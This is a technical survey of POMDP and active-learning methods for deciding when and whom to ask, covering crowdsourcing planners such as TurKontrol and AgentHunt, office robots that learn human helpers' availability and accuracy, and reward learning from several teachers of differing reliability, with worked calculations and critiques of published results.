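The requester therefore has to put a price on a wrong answer, which Dai and colleagues admit is hard for most people. Specifying the rest of the POMDP is harder still. In an informal trial reported in *A Programming Language With a POMDP Inside*, Lin, Mausam and Weld (2016) explained POMDPs to scientists from outside artificial intelligence and asked them to define the states for simple crowdsourcing problems. None produced a satisfactory definition. In the language the paper proposes, the requester writes only a short program containing a choice between asking another worker and returning the answer with the most votes. A compiler turns the program into a POMDP, using worker models that an expert wrote beforehand.

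### Workers the system cannot choose

TurKontrol's 22 states do not include competence, which was part of the state in this report's opening example. They leave it out because any worker on Mechanical Turk can take a posted job, so the system cannot put a question to a particular person. When the planner decides whether to buy a vote, the worker who will reply is unknown, so it gives every future worker the same $\gamma$, the average over known workers.

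The system uses its information about a worker only after that worker's vote arrives. In the example above, a first vote of "true" from an average worker moves the belief to 0.75. The same vote moves it to 0.89 if it comes from a worker with $\gamma = 0.2$, and only to 0.64 if the worker has $\gamma = 3$. Sending the question to the better worker would help a good deal, but the system can only give that worker's vote more weight.

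After submitting an answer, the system updates its record of everyone who voted. It treats the answer it has settled on as correct and applies a simple rule with a learning rate $\delta$:

- If the worker was right about a question of difficulty $d$, subtract $d\,\delta$ from $\gamma$.
- If the worker was wrong, add $(1-d)\,\delta$ to $\gamma$.

A worker thus gains most from a right answer to a hard question and loses most from a wrong answer to an easy one. Suppose that the three votes in the last row of the table came from three workers with $\gamma = 1$, that the system submits "true", and that $\delta = 0.1$. With a difficulty of 0.65, $\gamma$ improves to 0.935 for the two workers who voted "true" and worsens to 1.035 for the one who voted "false". But the system gave its answer only a 67 percent probability of being correct, so there is about a one-in-three chance that it rewarded two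 workers who were wrong and penalised the only one who was right.

The rule also tends to overestimate workers' accuracy. Suppose a worker whose true $\gamma$ is 1 answers 20 questions of difficulty 0.5 and gets 15 right and 5 wrong, as the formula predicts. With $\delta = 0.1$, each answer moves the estimate by 0.05, so it falls from 1 to 0.5. That estimate implies 85 percent accuracy on such questions, but the worker got only 75 percent right. Dai and colleagues say only that the rule "may work". They suggest shrinking $\delta$ over time, which slows the drift without reversing it, and mention Bayesian updating as a more sophisticated alternative.

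Dai and colleagues measured in simulation how much these records help. On a more complex task, described below, they compared a version of TurKontrol that tracked each worker with one that treated all workers as identical. Tracking raised the system's utility by 4.5 percent in one setting and 3.7 percent in another, both of which they had picked as favourable to tracking. They conclude that the average worker is a good approximation. That holds for a system that can use its records only to weigh votes it has already bought. They did not test how much the records would help a system that could choose whom to ask.

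### The evidence on yes-or-no questions

In the main simulations of the 22-state system, each vote cost 1 and the penalty for a wrong answer was 10, 100 or 1,000. Difficulty followed a uniform distribution, and the workers' $\gamma$ followed a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.2. Dai and colleagues compared TurKontrol with a majority vote that used at least as many votes as TurKontrol did on average, and at most two more. Over 1,000 runs per setting, TurKontrol's lead grew as the penalty increased.

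They then fixed the penalty at 1,000 and ran the system separately at nine levels of difficulty. To make the test harder, they gave it no information about individual workers and tuned the number of votes used for the majority to each level. TurKontrol was at least as accurate as the majority at every level, but it gained little on the easiest questions, where a plain vote already works, and on the hardest, where more votes hardly help. On questions of medium difficulty, workers sometimes agree at once and sometimes do not, so the system can buy fewer votes on some questions and more on others.

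The simulated workers, however, followed the same formula that the planner used, so the simulations show that planning helps if the model is right, but not whether it is right. To test the model on real people, Dai and colleagues showed 50 workers on Mechanical Turk 20 pairs of image descriptions and asked which description in each pair was better. They removed five workers as spammers. The votes cost $4.50. Three computer scientists agreed on the right answer and the difficulty of each pair, and the researchers used these labels to fit a $\gamma$ for each worker. They fitted the parameters on four-fifths of the pairs and tested them on the rest, rotating until they had tested every pair. The 2013 account adds an unsupervised version, which estimates answers, difficulties and error parameters together by expectation-maximisation.

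| Method | Accuracy with all 45 votes |
|---|---|
| Model fitted with expert labels | 80.01% |
| Model fitted without them | 80.0% |
| Majority vote | 80% |

With all 45 votes per question, the model was no more accurate than a majority vote. It was more accurate when the researchers drew random subsets of 3 to 11 votes. The supervised model with 5 votes was about as accurate as a majority vote with 11, and with 11 votes it reached 79.3 percent, almost its accuracy with all 45. The unsupervised model also beat the majority vote, by a smaller margin. On this task, a requester with expert labels for a few questions could therefore have matched a majority vote with about half as many votes.

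For each of the 20 pairs, the researchers sampled 50,000 subsets of the same 45 workers, so the averages are precise only for those pairs. They also count it in the model's favour that it was more confident in its answers than the majority (82.2 against 63.6 percent), but the majority's figure is just its share of the votes. If 64 percent of 45 independent workers choose an answer, the probability that it is right can be far higher than 64 percent.

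The 20 percent of errors included four pairs that the models frequently missed, and on those four the crowd as a whole disagreed with the experts. TurKontrol's formula cannot represent such questions because it never puts a worker's accuracy below one half. Under the formula, enough votes will settle any question with a difficulty below 1, but on these four pairs more votes would only have made the system surer of an answer that the experts rejected.

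### Paying for improvements as well as votes

The live test used a longer task in which workers write and improve a description of a picture. One worker writes a first version and another tries to improve it. Other workers may then vote on which version is better, and the winner goes to the next round. TurKit, an earlier toolkit, ran this process with a fixed rule of two votes per round, plus a third if the first two disagreed.

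TurKontrol's state here is a pair of qualities, $q$ for the old text and $q'$ for the new one. A text has quality $q$ if an average diligent worker has a probability of $1-q$ of improving it. The system can buy a vote, buy an improvement or submit the better text. Unlike a vote, an improvement changes the state, because it produces a new text. The difficulty of a vote depends on how close the two texts are:

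$$d = 1 - |q-q'|^{M}$$

The simulations use $M = 0.5$, so comparing texts of quality 0.50 and 0.75 has a difficulty of 0.5, and comparing texts of quality 0.50 and 0.59 has a difficulty of 0.7. Like the Boltzmann-rational teacher, people make more mistakes when the options are close. A vote also changes the system's quality estimates for both texts. If a good worker fails to produce a clear improvement, the old text was probably good already.

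Dai and colleagues ran TurKontrol and TurKit on 40 new pictures with 655 workers. An improvement cost 5 cents and a vote cost 1 cent. TurKontrol, planning three steps ahead, bought an average of 6.25 improvements per picture and 2.32 votes per improvement, which came to about 46 cents per picture. The researchers gave TurKit the same budget. Other workers then scored the final descriptions for quality.

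TurKontrol's descriptions averaged 0.67 and TurKit's 0.60, a statistically significant difference of about 11 percent. TurKit needed 8.76 improvements to reach the same average, which cost 28.7 percent more.

The two systems spent similar amounts on votes, but at different times. TurKontrol bought none in the first two rounds, when almost anyone could improve the text, and more in later rounds, when a new version was as likely to be worse as better. For one photograph, TurKontrol bought 14 votes and TurKit bought 13. In the sixth round TurKontrol collected six unanimous votes and ended with a description that identified Gene Hackman in the film *The Conversation*, looking at a tape recorder hidden in a toolbox. TurKit took three votes in that round and, in the researchers' opinion, kept the wrong text, ending with a description of Hackman wondering how to repair a hotel toilet.

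The experiment compared whole systems, so it does not show how much of the gain came from keeping records on individual workers. The researchers mention one case in which TurKontrol accepted a single vote because the voter had a good record. Most of their observations were about when to request votes and when to stop, which a system without such records could also have learned.

Other researchers have reproduced the planner only in simulation. Petuchowski and Lease (2014), in *TURKPF*, rebuilt it with a particle filter, which represents a belief as a set of sample values. They could not obtain the original training data, but they found broadly similar performance. Dai and colleagues had found that planning further ahead helped when votes and improvements were cheap. Petuchowski and Lease found no clear relation between how far ahead the system planned and how well it did, and they could not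 explain the difference.

### Asking the same question another way

A system that cannot choose which workers answer may still be able to choose how to ask the question. In *Dynamically Switching between Synergistic Workflows for Crowdsourcing*, Lin, Mausam and Weld (2012) built AgentHunt, a successor to TurKontrol that makes this choice. Workers labeled names in sentences, for instance by saying whether "Nixon" refers to a politician or a film. One version of the question showed them the openings of several Wikipedia articles and asked which one matched the name. The other asked them to pick the right set of category tags directly.

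Each version has its own difficulty for each item, and each worker has a separate $\gamma$ for each version, since a worker may do well with one form of question and badly with another. The state is now $(d_1, d_2, v)$, which gives 11 × 11 × 2 = 242 states after rounding the difficulties. The system can buy a vote using either version or submit an answer. If workers' votes on the tag question conflict, the belief shifts towards that question being hard for this item, and it becomes better to buy a vote on the Wikipedia question.

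To set the starting values, the researchers paid $60 for 40 answers to each version of 50 items. The tag version was very slightly easier on average, so AgentHunt always began with it, and TurKontrol used only that version. They then tested the systems on 106 new items, with one expert's labels as the truth and a penalty of 100 for a wrong answer. Since TurKontrol spent less than AgentHunt, they also ran it with a penalty of 300, which made it buy more votes. A fourth system, AgentHuntRL, had no training data and learned its parameters as it worked.

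| System | Correct out of 106 | Average cost per item, in votes |
|---|---|---|
| TurKontrol | 91 | 4.21 |
| TurKontrol with the higher penalty | 90 | 6.26 |
| AgentHunt | 98 | 5.81 |
| AgentHuntRL | 99 | 7.25 |

AgentHunt made 8 errors, compared with 15 or 16 for TurKontrol. Two more votes per item did not help TurKontrol, which Dai and colleagues attributed to chance. Another possible reason is that workers shown the same confusing list of tags tend to make the same mistake, in which case more answers to the same version would add little. Workers might not repeat that mistake on the Wikipedia question, because it is confusing in different places.

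AgentHuntRL's result suggests that the system can work without a training phase, although it paid for more votes. Its utility after costs and penalties was close to AgentHunt's, and the difference was not statistically significant, but with only 106 items, the test could easily have missed a modest difference.

### Spreading a budget over many items

TurKontrol and AgentHunt treat each item separately and weigh every vote against a fixed penalty. Many requesters instead have a fixed sum to spend on a large collection, so each vote they buy for one item leaves less money for the others. It may then be best to give up on the hardest items.

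Kamar, Hacker and Horvitz (2012), in *Combining Human and Machine Intelligence in Large-scale Crowdsourcing*, studied this problem with data from Galaxy Zoo, a project in which volunteers classify photographs of galaxies. Their system learned from past records to predict both the final classification of a galaxy and the next volunteer's vote. Its inputs included the votes so far, the past performance of the people who cast them, and 453 features that software had extracted from each image. Looking a few votes ahead was of little use, because for some galaxies even ten identical votes in a row would not change the system's prediction. The planner therefore simulated complete sequences of future votes to estimate whether hiring another volunteer would be worthwhile.

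On 1,000 test galaxies with 44,350 recorded votes, the system reached 95 percent accuracy using 23 percent of the votes. With 47 percent, it matched the accuracy of using them all. When given a fixed budget for the whole set, it bought each vote for the galaxy where it expected the greatest gain, which did better than spreading votes at random at every budget. The "correct" classification was the one on which at least 80 percent of all the volunteers had agreed, or "undecidable" if there was none. Accuracy therefore measures how well the system predicted the full crowd's verdict, which astronomers share in more than 90 percent of the decided cases.

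Kamar and colleagues only partly relaxed TurKontrol's limit. Their system uses workers' records to interpret the votes it already has, but it predicts the next vote from average worker statistics. They left the choice of individual workers to later work.

*Statistical Decision Making for Optimal Budget Allocation in Crowd Labeling* (Chen, Lin and Zhou, 2014) distinguishes a pull marketplace such as Mechanical Turk, where workers pick their jobs, from a push marketplace, where the requester assigns each job to a known person. For the pull case, the paper describes each item by the share $\theta$ of the crowd that would label it positive, and defines the true label as the majority's. An item with $\theta$ near 0.5 is hard to label because the crowd is almost evenly split.

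They illustrate the problem with three items and enough money for one more label. The figures below hold if all values of $\theta$ were equally likely at the start.

| Labels so far | Chance that the best guess is right | Expected gain from one more label | Gain if the label turns out well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes | 0.875 | 0 | 0.063 |
| Yes, no | 0.500 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Yes | 0.750 | 0 | 0.125 |

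The item with conflicting labels should come first. For the other two, a myopic rule has the same problem as in the image example. Their expected gain is zero, so the rule ranks the item with one label no higher than the item with two. Chen and colleagues therefore rank items by the last column, the gain under the more favourable of the two possible labels, which they call the optimistic knowledge gradient. It takes only slightly more computation than the expected gain, and it puts the item with one label ahead of the item with two.

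They prove that in the pull case, if workers err only because an item is ambiguous, this rule's accuracy tends to 100 percent as the budget grows. The proof does not establish how quickly, and it defines the correct answer as the crowd's majority answer, so the guarantee would not have helped with the four pairs of descriptions on which the crowd and the experts disagreed.

In the push case, the system estimates each worker's reliability from the labels as they come in. The same rule then picks an item and a worker together, so the reliability estimates now affect who labels the item. This requires a workforce in which the requester can assign items to specific people. Chen and colleagues give the example of a team of annotators at Microsoft's search engine, Bing.

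## A robot that learns which office workers can help it

A mobile robot in an office building can choose whom to ask for help, because it can drive to a particular person's door. It needs help mainly when it loses track of where it is, for instance when a crowd interferes with its sensors. Office workers can tell it, but they may be out, busy or wrong. Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey (2011), in *Learning Accuracy and Availability of Humans Who Help Mobile Robots*, built a model in which the robot plans around these limits and learns how accurate and available each person is as it works. The office workers only tell the robot where it is; the next section covers questions about what it should aim for.

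### From an oracle to a person in an office

The model extends the one in *Oracular Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Armstrong-Crews and Veloso, 2007). In an oracular POMDP, the robot receives no observations from its environment. At each step, it either acts or incurs a fixed penalty to consult an oracle, which is available in every state and reveals the exact state.

One consultation removes all uncertainty, so the robot only has to compare the penalty for asking the oracle with the expected loss from acting in doubt. Suppose it is 75 percent sure which of two offices it has reached, and its next move earns 10 points if it is right and loses 10 if it is wrong. Acting at once is worth 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 10 = 5 points on average, and asking first is worth 10 minus the penalty, so the robot should ask whenever the penalty is below 5. *An approximate algorithm for solving oracular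 POMDPs* (2008) describes a shortcut that uses this comparison after first solving the problem as if the state were visible. Armstrong-Crews and Veloso could solve a problem with hundreds of thousands of combinations of action and state.

Rosenthal and colleagues replace the oracle with one person per office. The robot can ask only the person at its current location $s$, and three numbers describe that person:

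- *Availability*, $\alpha_s$, is the probability that the person replies at all.
- *Accuracy*, $\eta_s$, is the probability that a reply is correct, given that there is one.
- *Cost*, $\lambda_s$, is what the robot pays if the person replies.

The first two give the observation function for a question asked at $s$:

$$P(\text{correct location}) = \alpha_s\,\eta_s, \qquad P(\text{wrong location}) = \alpha_s(1-\eta_s), \qquad P(\text{no reply}) = 1-\alpha_s$$

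The robot needs separate numbers for availability and accuracy because silence and error have different consequences. A person with availability 0.9 and accuracy 0.6 answers 54 percent of requests correctly, as does a person with availability 0.6 and accuracy 0.9. But the first gives a wrong answer to 36 percent of requests and the second to only 6 percent. After a silence, the robot can tell that it still needs help, whereas a wrong answer may send it in the wrong direction.

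This model has no penalty for an unanswered request, on the reasoning that it hasn't bothered anyone. The planner can therefore try people who are often out.

A robot's route determines which people will be around to help it. This doesn't matter if the robot relies on an oracle, which is the same everywhere. Rosenthal and colleagues studied the availability of people in 78 offices and modelled part of their building as a graph of 60 locations, including 37 offices. The robot received a reward of 100 for reaching a laboratory and a penalty of 1 for each answer. The best plan was longer than the shortest path but passed more people who were likely to be in. They infer that more trips would succeed this way, but they report only the planned route, not success rates.

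### Learning the numbers on the job

The robot knows the costs in advance but has to learn the workers' availability and accuracy. Earlier learners also used queries to improve a partly known POMDP. One example is MEDUSA, which Jaulmes, Pineau and Precup describe in *Active Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*. According to Rosenthal and colleagues, such methods keep many candidate models, solve each of them, and consult an oracle when the solutions call for different actions. Their own algorithm, LM-HOP, keeps one model and needs no oracle.

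At each step, the robot either explores by taking a random action or follows its current plan. To choose, it draws a random number $\rho$, presumably between 0 and 1, and compares it with $1/t$, where $t$ counts the runs so far. In the published pseudocode, the robot explores when $\rho > 1/t$, so it never explores in the first run and acts at random 99 percent of the time in the hundredth. The inequality is probably reversed, since exploration should fade as the robot learns.

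If the robot asks a question, it updates its estimates for every office, because it does not know for certain which one it is at. Write $b(s)$ for its belief that it is at office $s$. The availability estimates change as follows:

$$\hat\alpha_s \leftarrow \left(1-\frac{b(s)}{t}\right)\hat\alpha_s + \frac{b(s)}{t}\,r$$

Here $r$ is 1 if someone replied and 0 if nobody did. The robot updates its accuracy estimates in a similar way. A reply of "you are at office 2" raises the estimate for the person in office 2 and lowers it for the others, each in proportion to the robot's belief that it was at their door. This belief thus serves as a rough gold question. If the robot is confident but wrong about its location, it will lower its accuracy estimates for people who answered correctly.

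Solving the POMDP again after every question would take too long, so LM-HOP replans only when the data no longer fit the numbers behind the current plan. For a person whom the robot has asked $n$ times, it computes

$$\chi^2 = \frac{(\text{replies}-n\alpha_s)^2}{n\alpha_s} + \frac{(\text{silences}-n(1-\alpha_s))^2}{n(1-\alpha_s)}$$

and replans if the result exceeds 3.84, the threshold for 95 percent confidence. Suppose the plan assumes an availability of 0.7 and the robot has asked 20 times, so that it expects 14 replies. With 10 replies, the statistic is 16/14 + 16/6 = 3.81 and the plan stands. With 9 it is 25/14 + 25/6 = 5.95, and the robot replans. Because the robot repeats the test many times, some alarms will be false, but a false alarm costs only some computing.

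### A benchmark with five states

Rosenthal and colleagues tested LM-HOP in simulation on a small problem. The robot starts at state 1 and chooses between two moves. Move B takes it to office 2 with probability 0.75 and to office 3 with probability 0.25, and move C reverses these probabilities. The robot may then ask the occupant where it is, which reduces its reward by 1 if they reply. One more move takes it to a final state with a reward of +10 or −10, and the move that earns +10 from office 2 earns −10 from office 3.

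The occupants' true availabilities were 70 and 40 percent. The robot started with estimates of zero for both, so its first plan did not include asking anyone. After 5,000 runs in which every reply was correct, the estimates were 67 and 41 percent. The robot replanned 20 to 30 times when it learned only availability, and 30 to 40 times when it learned accuracy as well. Rosenthal and colleagues say earlier methods replan between a thousand and a million times on a problem of similar size.

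The rewards, averaged over 10,000 runs, are less favourable:

| Strategy | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Always explore | −0.215 |
| LM-HOP | 3.021 |
| Always follow the current plan | 4.742 |
| Best plan, with the true values known | 5.577 |

With no discounting, as in the oracle example, a robot that never asks anyone and acts on the odds alone earns 5 on average. LM-HOP therefore earned less than a robot that ignored the people in the offices would. Rosenthal and colleagues still prefer LM-HOP to always following the plan, which they say earned very little whenever the robot first chose the path with the less available person. But they also conclude that LM-HOP earned consistently higher rewards than both alternatives, which does not match the averages.

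The figure of 3.021 is also hard to reconcile with either version of the exploration rule. If exploration decreased as $1/t$, the robot would make a random first move in only about ten of the 10,000 runs, too few to lower the average much. Under the rule as published, it would act at random almost all the time and earn about −0.2. The experiments may have used a different schedule, or the robot may have computed poor plans during the runs.

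### Who gets the blame for a silence

In this benchmark, silence is evidence about where the robot is. Suppose the robot knows how often each occupant is available, all replies are correct, and it may ask only once. If it heads for office 2, whose occupant is usually in, and nobody answers, its belief that it reached office 2 falls from 0.75 to 0.60. If it heads for office 3, whose occupant is usually out, silence raises its belief that it reached office 3 from 0.75 to 0.86. The average reward is higher for heading to office 3 (8.0) than to office 2 (6.4), because silence from the person less likely to answer makes the robot more confident that it arrived where it meant to go.

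This works only if the availability estimates are right, and the robot has to learn them from the same unanswered requests. Rosenthal and colleagues acknowledge that the estimates may never reach the true values, and give the example of two people, one always available and the other never. Suppose the robot is 75 percent sure that it is at the first person's door, and nobody answers. It must be at the other door, but it can't tell this if it doesn't yet know how available each person is. If it uses its earlier belief about where it is, it attributes three quarters of the missed response to the person who is always there.

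Asking more questions does not correct this. If the robot takes the benchmark's two routes equally often and always weights its updates by the belief it held before asking, its estimates settle at 62.5 and 37.5 percent for true availabilities of 100 and 0 percent. For true availabilities of 70 and 40 percent, the same calculation gives 59 and 51. The published estimates of 67 and 41 are much closer to the truth, so the experiments probably used a belief that already took the reply into account. A correct reply tells the robot whose door it was at, so it remains uncertain only when no one answers.

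If the robot kept a joint belief over its location and everyone's availability, as in the opening example, it could use later evidence to attribute an earlier silence to the right person. LM-HOP keeps only a running average for each person, so it cannot make that correction. But it avoids planning over an unknown model, which a later section shows takes a lot of computation.

### Asking the same person again

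A robot with a noisy sensor can take several readings and let the errors cancel out. Rosenthal and colleagues point out that this fails with people, because a person asked the same question twice will give the same answer.

Suppose there are two equally likely locations, and that a sensor and a person are each right 80 percent of the time. After one answer, the robot's belief in the location named is 0.80 in either case. If two more independent sensor readings agree with the first, the belief rises to

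$$\frac{0.8^3}{0.8^3+0.2^3} = \frac{0.512}{0.520} = 0.985$$

If the person simply repeats the first answer twice, the robot's belief should stay at 0.80. If the robot treated the three replies as independent, its belief would rise to 0.985, but it would still be wrong one time in five.

Rosenthal and colleagues state this as fact but do not test it. People sometimes change their answers, as Dawid and Skene's first anaesthetist did when rating the same forms again weeks later. But a little inconsistency makes asking again only slightly more useful. If the person repeats the first answer nine times out of ten and otherwise judges afresh, a second matching reply raises the robot's confidence in the answer only from 0.80 to 0.81. A matching reply from a different person of equal accuracy raises it to 0.94, provided the two make mistakes independently. It is therefore usually better for the robot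 to drive to another office than to ask the same person again.

The model does not include this persistence. Its state stays the same after a question, and each reply is drawn independently, so a planner will overvalue asking again. In the benchmark, where silence has no penalty, it could plan to keep asking until the occupant answered and expect a reward of 9. Rosenthal and colleagues correct for this outside the model by having the robot take the best action other than asking if nobody answers. This rule handles repeated silences but not repeated errors. To represent those errors, the hidden state would have to include the answer each person will keep giving.

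### What happened when robots asked people

Later work has mostly refined the idea of availability. For *Mobile Robot Planning to Seek Help with Spatially-Situated Tasks*, Rosenthal and Veloso surveyed potential helpers about how far they would travel, when a robot could interrupt them and how often they would help. They used the answers in a planner designed to limit interruptions and the time a task takes.

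*Modeling Human Helpfulness with Individual and Contextual Factors for Robot Planning* (Nanavati, Mavrogiannis and colleagues, 2021) measured how people responded to a robot's requests for help in an online game. The 140 participants did timed jobs in a virtual office while a delivery robot sometimes asked them to lead it to a room. They led it to the right room in 29.3 percent of cases, declined in 21.3 percent, ignored it in 45.3 percent, and helped wrongly or by mistake in the other 4.1 percent. In Rosenthal and colleagues' terms, availability was about 33 percent and accuracy about 88 percent, so lack of help was a much bigger problem than bad help.

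Availability also varied with the situation. Nanavati and colleagues fitted a logistic model that predicts whether a person will help from their hidden helpfulness, how busy they are and how often the robot has recently asked them. When the robot had asked on two of every five recent encounters, the model gives an average person a 49 percent chance of helping when free, 20 percent when moderately busy and 4 percent when very busy. Individual differences were just as large. At moderate busyness, a person one standard deviation more helpful than average would help 74 percent of the time, and a person one standard deviation less helpful would help 2 percent of the time. A single availability figure would not distinguish an unhelpful person from a helpful one whom the robot kept asking at bad times.

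They then put the model into a planner that keeps a belief about how helpful each person is and can ask for help partly to refine that belief. In a second study, 50 people played with this robot and with one that tracked individuals but ignored how busy they were, much like the 2011 model with Bayesian learning added. The first robot made fewer requests (an average of 7.8 against 10.4) and received slightly more help. It reached about as many correct rooms, so its advantage was mainly that it made fewer requests that people would have refused.

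Neither robot had to judge how good the help was. *Mixed-Initiative Dialog for Human-Robot Collaborative Manipulation* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested another robot on household tasks with 18 people. It estimated from the conversation how likely a person was to agree to a request, but it too did not judge the help, because it assumed that anyone who agreed would do the job perfectly. It completed 78 percent of the tasks, compared with 28 percent for a system that relied on a language model alone. *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (2026) finds a similar gap in earlier studies, which do not examine how helpers with different knowledge perform when the robot makes the same request.

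It is less clear how much a robot loses by misjudging a helper's accuracy. *HARPS* (2021) reports simulations that varied both the helper's true accuracy and the accuracy the robot assumed. Help from a person who was right half the time was no better than no help. The assumed accuracy had no clear effect on average, although pessimistic assumptions did slightly better.

In *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026) include the quality of help in the decision to ask. Their robot explores unfamiliar terrain and can alert a remote operator, who may send it a new waypoint. The operator's expertise is part of the hidden state of a POMDP. A neural network uses the recent history to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and how much it would make after an intervention, without computing an explicit belief about the operator's expertise. The training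 data measure helpfulness by the extra area explored after past interventions, so nobody has to know the right answer. To check whether the robot would have recovered anyway, the researchers replayed 40 simulated situations with and without help. Interventions increased the explored area by 7.7 square metres on average.

Twenty people, mostly novices, then supervised a real four-legged robot while also checking the objects it had detected. Each did three ten-minute sessions.

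| | No alerts | Alerts from fixed thresholds | Learned alerts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Alerts per session | none | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Alerts followed by a useful intervention | none | 47% | 63% |

Participants also reported the lowest workload with the learned alerts. The study does not separate the value of judging the operator from the value of noticing sooner that the robot is stuck. In the simulations, a system that predicted only the robot's own progress explored 224.5 square metres with expert-like helpers and 215.9 with novice-like ones. Adding the prediction of helpfulness increased the area to 232.0 with the expert-like helpers, but only to 217.0 with the novice-like ones. Each session had a single operator, so the robot could choose when to ask for help but not whom to ask.

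## Choosing the teacher whose next answer is worth most

Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, found that a learner choosing which of several people to ask often does better by not asking the most reliable one. People make more mistakes when two options are close in value, so their mistakes contain information about how close the options are, which a teacher who never errs cannot provide.

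Barnett and colleagues simplify the problem by assuming that the learner knows every teacher's competence from the start and that only the teachers' values are hidden. The learner can therefore calculate, before asking anyone, how much it expects to learn from one answer by each teacher.

### The selection rule

Their example is a system that recommends restaurants. Each restaurant $i$ has a list of features $\varphi_i$: cleanliness and spiciness, each from 1 to 10, and a 1 or 0 for whether it suits vegans. The restaurant's value is the weighted sum $w \cdot \varphi_i$. The weights $w$ are hidden and are the same for all teachers. In each round, the learner draws two restaurants at random, chooses a teacher and asks which restaurant is better.

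The teachers are Boltzmann-rational, each with their own known $\beta$. Write $x = \varphi_i - \varphi_j$ for the difference in features, so that $w \cdot x$ is the gap in value. Let $I$ be $+1$ if the teacher prefers restaurant $i$ and $-1$ if they prefer $j$. In this notation, the Boltzmann formula for the teacher's answer and Bayes' rule for the learner's new belief become

$$P(I \mid w, \beta) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-I\beta\,(w\cdot x)}}, \qquad P(w \mid I,\beta) = \frac{P(I \mid w,\beta)\,P(w)}{\int P(I \mid w',\beta)\,P(w')\,dw'}$$

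To compare teachers, the learner needs a measure of how wrong a belief is. Barnett and colleagues use two. If $Q$ is a belief and $w^*$ are the true weights, the mean squared error and the log loss are

$$\text{MSE}(Q, w^*) = \int Q(w)\,\lVert w-w^*\rVert^2\,dw, \qquad \text{LL}(Q, w^*) = -\log Q(w^*)$$

Mean squared error measures how far the belief lies from the truth on average, while log loss measures only how much probability the belief gives to the truth. Suppose there is one weight, whose true value is 4. A belief split evenly between 4 and 5 has the same log loss, 0.69, as a belief split evenly between 4 and −9, but their mean squared errors are 0.5 and 84.5.

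The learner cannot compute either measure directly, because it does not know the true weights. It averages over its current belief instead. For each teacher, it supposes that each possible $w$ is the truth, works out how likely that teacher would be to give each answer, updates its belief accordingly and scores the result. It then asks the teacher with the lowest expected score:

$$\beta^* = \underset{\beta}{\arg\min}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{w \sim P(w)}\; \mathbb{E}_{I \sim P(I \mid w,\beta)}\big[\,M\big(P(\cdot \mid I,\beta),\, w\big)\big]$$

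Here $M$ is either of the two measures. With the mean squared error, the expected score is twice the variance that will remain in the belief. With the log loss, it is the belief's remaining entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) make the same point about the log loss in *Human irrationality*. The log-loss version therefore chooses the teacher whose answer should give the most information about the weights. Both versions are myopic because they consider only the next answer.

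### Why a mistake can be informative

Suppose restaurant A is slightly better than restaurant B. A perfect teacher always chooses A, and would do the same if A were far better, so its choices don't show the size of the gap. A teacher who chooses A 70 percent of the time reveals more about it. If $\beta$ is known to be 1, the learner can invert the Boltzmann formula and estimate the gap as $\log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85$. If the teacher had chosen A 95 percent of the time, the estimate would be 2.94.

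Fisher information measures how precisely an answer of this kind pins down the gap. Write $\Delta$ for the gap and $p$ for the probability that the teacher picks the better item. If $\Delta$ grows slightly, the log-probability of a right answer rises at the rate $\beta(1-p)$ and that of a wrong answer falls at the rate $\beta p$. The Fisher information is the average of the squares of these two rates:

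$$p\,\beta^2(1-p)^2 + (1-p)\,\beta^2p^2 = \beta^2\,p(1-p)$$

The two factors pull in opposite directions. A higher $\beta$ makes the teacher's choices respond more sharply to the gap, which raises the first factor. It also pushes $p$ towards 1, where every answer is the same and $p(1-p)$ vanishes. For a fixed gap, setting the derivative with respect to $\beta$ to zero gives

$$\beta\Delta\,(2p-1) = 2$$

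which holds when $\beta\Delta$ is about 2.4. The most informative teacher about the size of a gap is thus right about 92 percent of the time. For a gap of 1:

| $\beta$ | Accuracy | Information per answer | Answers needed to estimate the gap to within about 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.197 | 510 |
| 2.4 | 91.7% | 0.439 | 230 |
| 4 | 98.2% | 0.283 | 350 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.005 | 22,000 |

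The last column gives the number of independent answers needed to reduce the standard error to 0.1. The figure for $\beta = 10$ is very rough, because 22,000 answers from such a teacher would contain only about one mistake.

Which teacher is best depends on the gap. The best $\beta$ is 4.8 for a gap of 0.5 and 1.2 for a gap of 2. A teacher with $\beta = 4$ tells the learner more than one with $\beta = 1$ when the gap is below about 1.1. At a gap of 2, an answer from the less reliable teacher, with $\beta = 1$, carries 20 times as much information as one from the teacher with $\beta = 4$.

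Barnett and colleagues prove that the learner's belief converges on the true weights if it keeps asking random questions and every teacher's $\beta$ is positive and finite. On average, each answer shifts the odds from any false weights towards the true ones, and these shifts add up without limit. The proof fails when $\beta$ is zero, because the teacher is guessing and the answers do not depend on the weights. It also fails when $\beta$ is infinite, because a perfect teacher gives identical answers under any two sets of weights that rank the items in the same order. A learner that always asked the teacher with the highest finite $\beta$ would also converge eventually, so convergence is not a reason to prefer the selection rule, which can only make it faster.

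Chan and colleagues found the same effect in a broader setting, where a robot watches what people do. They proved that in some simple choice problems, a perfectly rational person's behaviour reveals nothing about their reward function, while a Boltzmann-rational person's choice probabilities identify it exactly. In one of their simulations, a driver merging into traffic had one of four possible reward functions. A driver who planned seven steps ahead behaved much the same under all four, so the robot gained almost no information (0.004, where certainty would be about 1.39). It gained 0.696 from drivers who planned only three steps ahead, because those who cared enough about speed sometimes left the road to overtake.

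### Settle the order first, then the size

The Fisher information describes how precisely an answer measures a gap that the learner already knows roughly. At the beginning, the learner may not know which of two items is better, and then it needs a reliable teacher. The next table gives the expected information from one answer, in bits, under two beliefs, each with two equally likely values for the gap. In the first, the gap is −1 or +1, so only the order of the items is in doubt. In the second, it is 1 or 3, so only the size of the gap is in doubt.

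| $\beta$ | Order in doubt (−1 or +1) | Size in doubt (1 or 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.160 | 0.072 |
| 2.4 | 0.587 | 0.040 |
| 4 | 0.870 | 0.009 |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.00002 |

One answer from the teacher with $\beta = 10$ practically settles the order, but this teacher is almost useless for the size.

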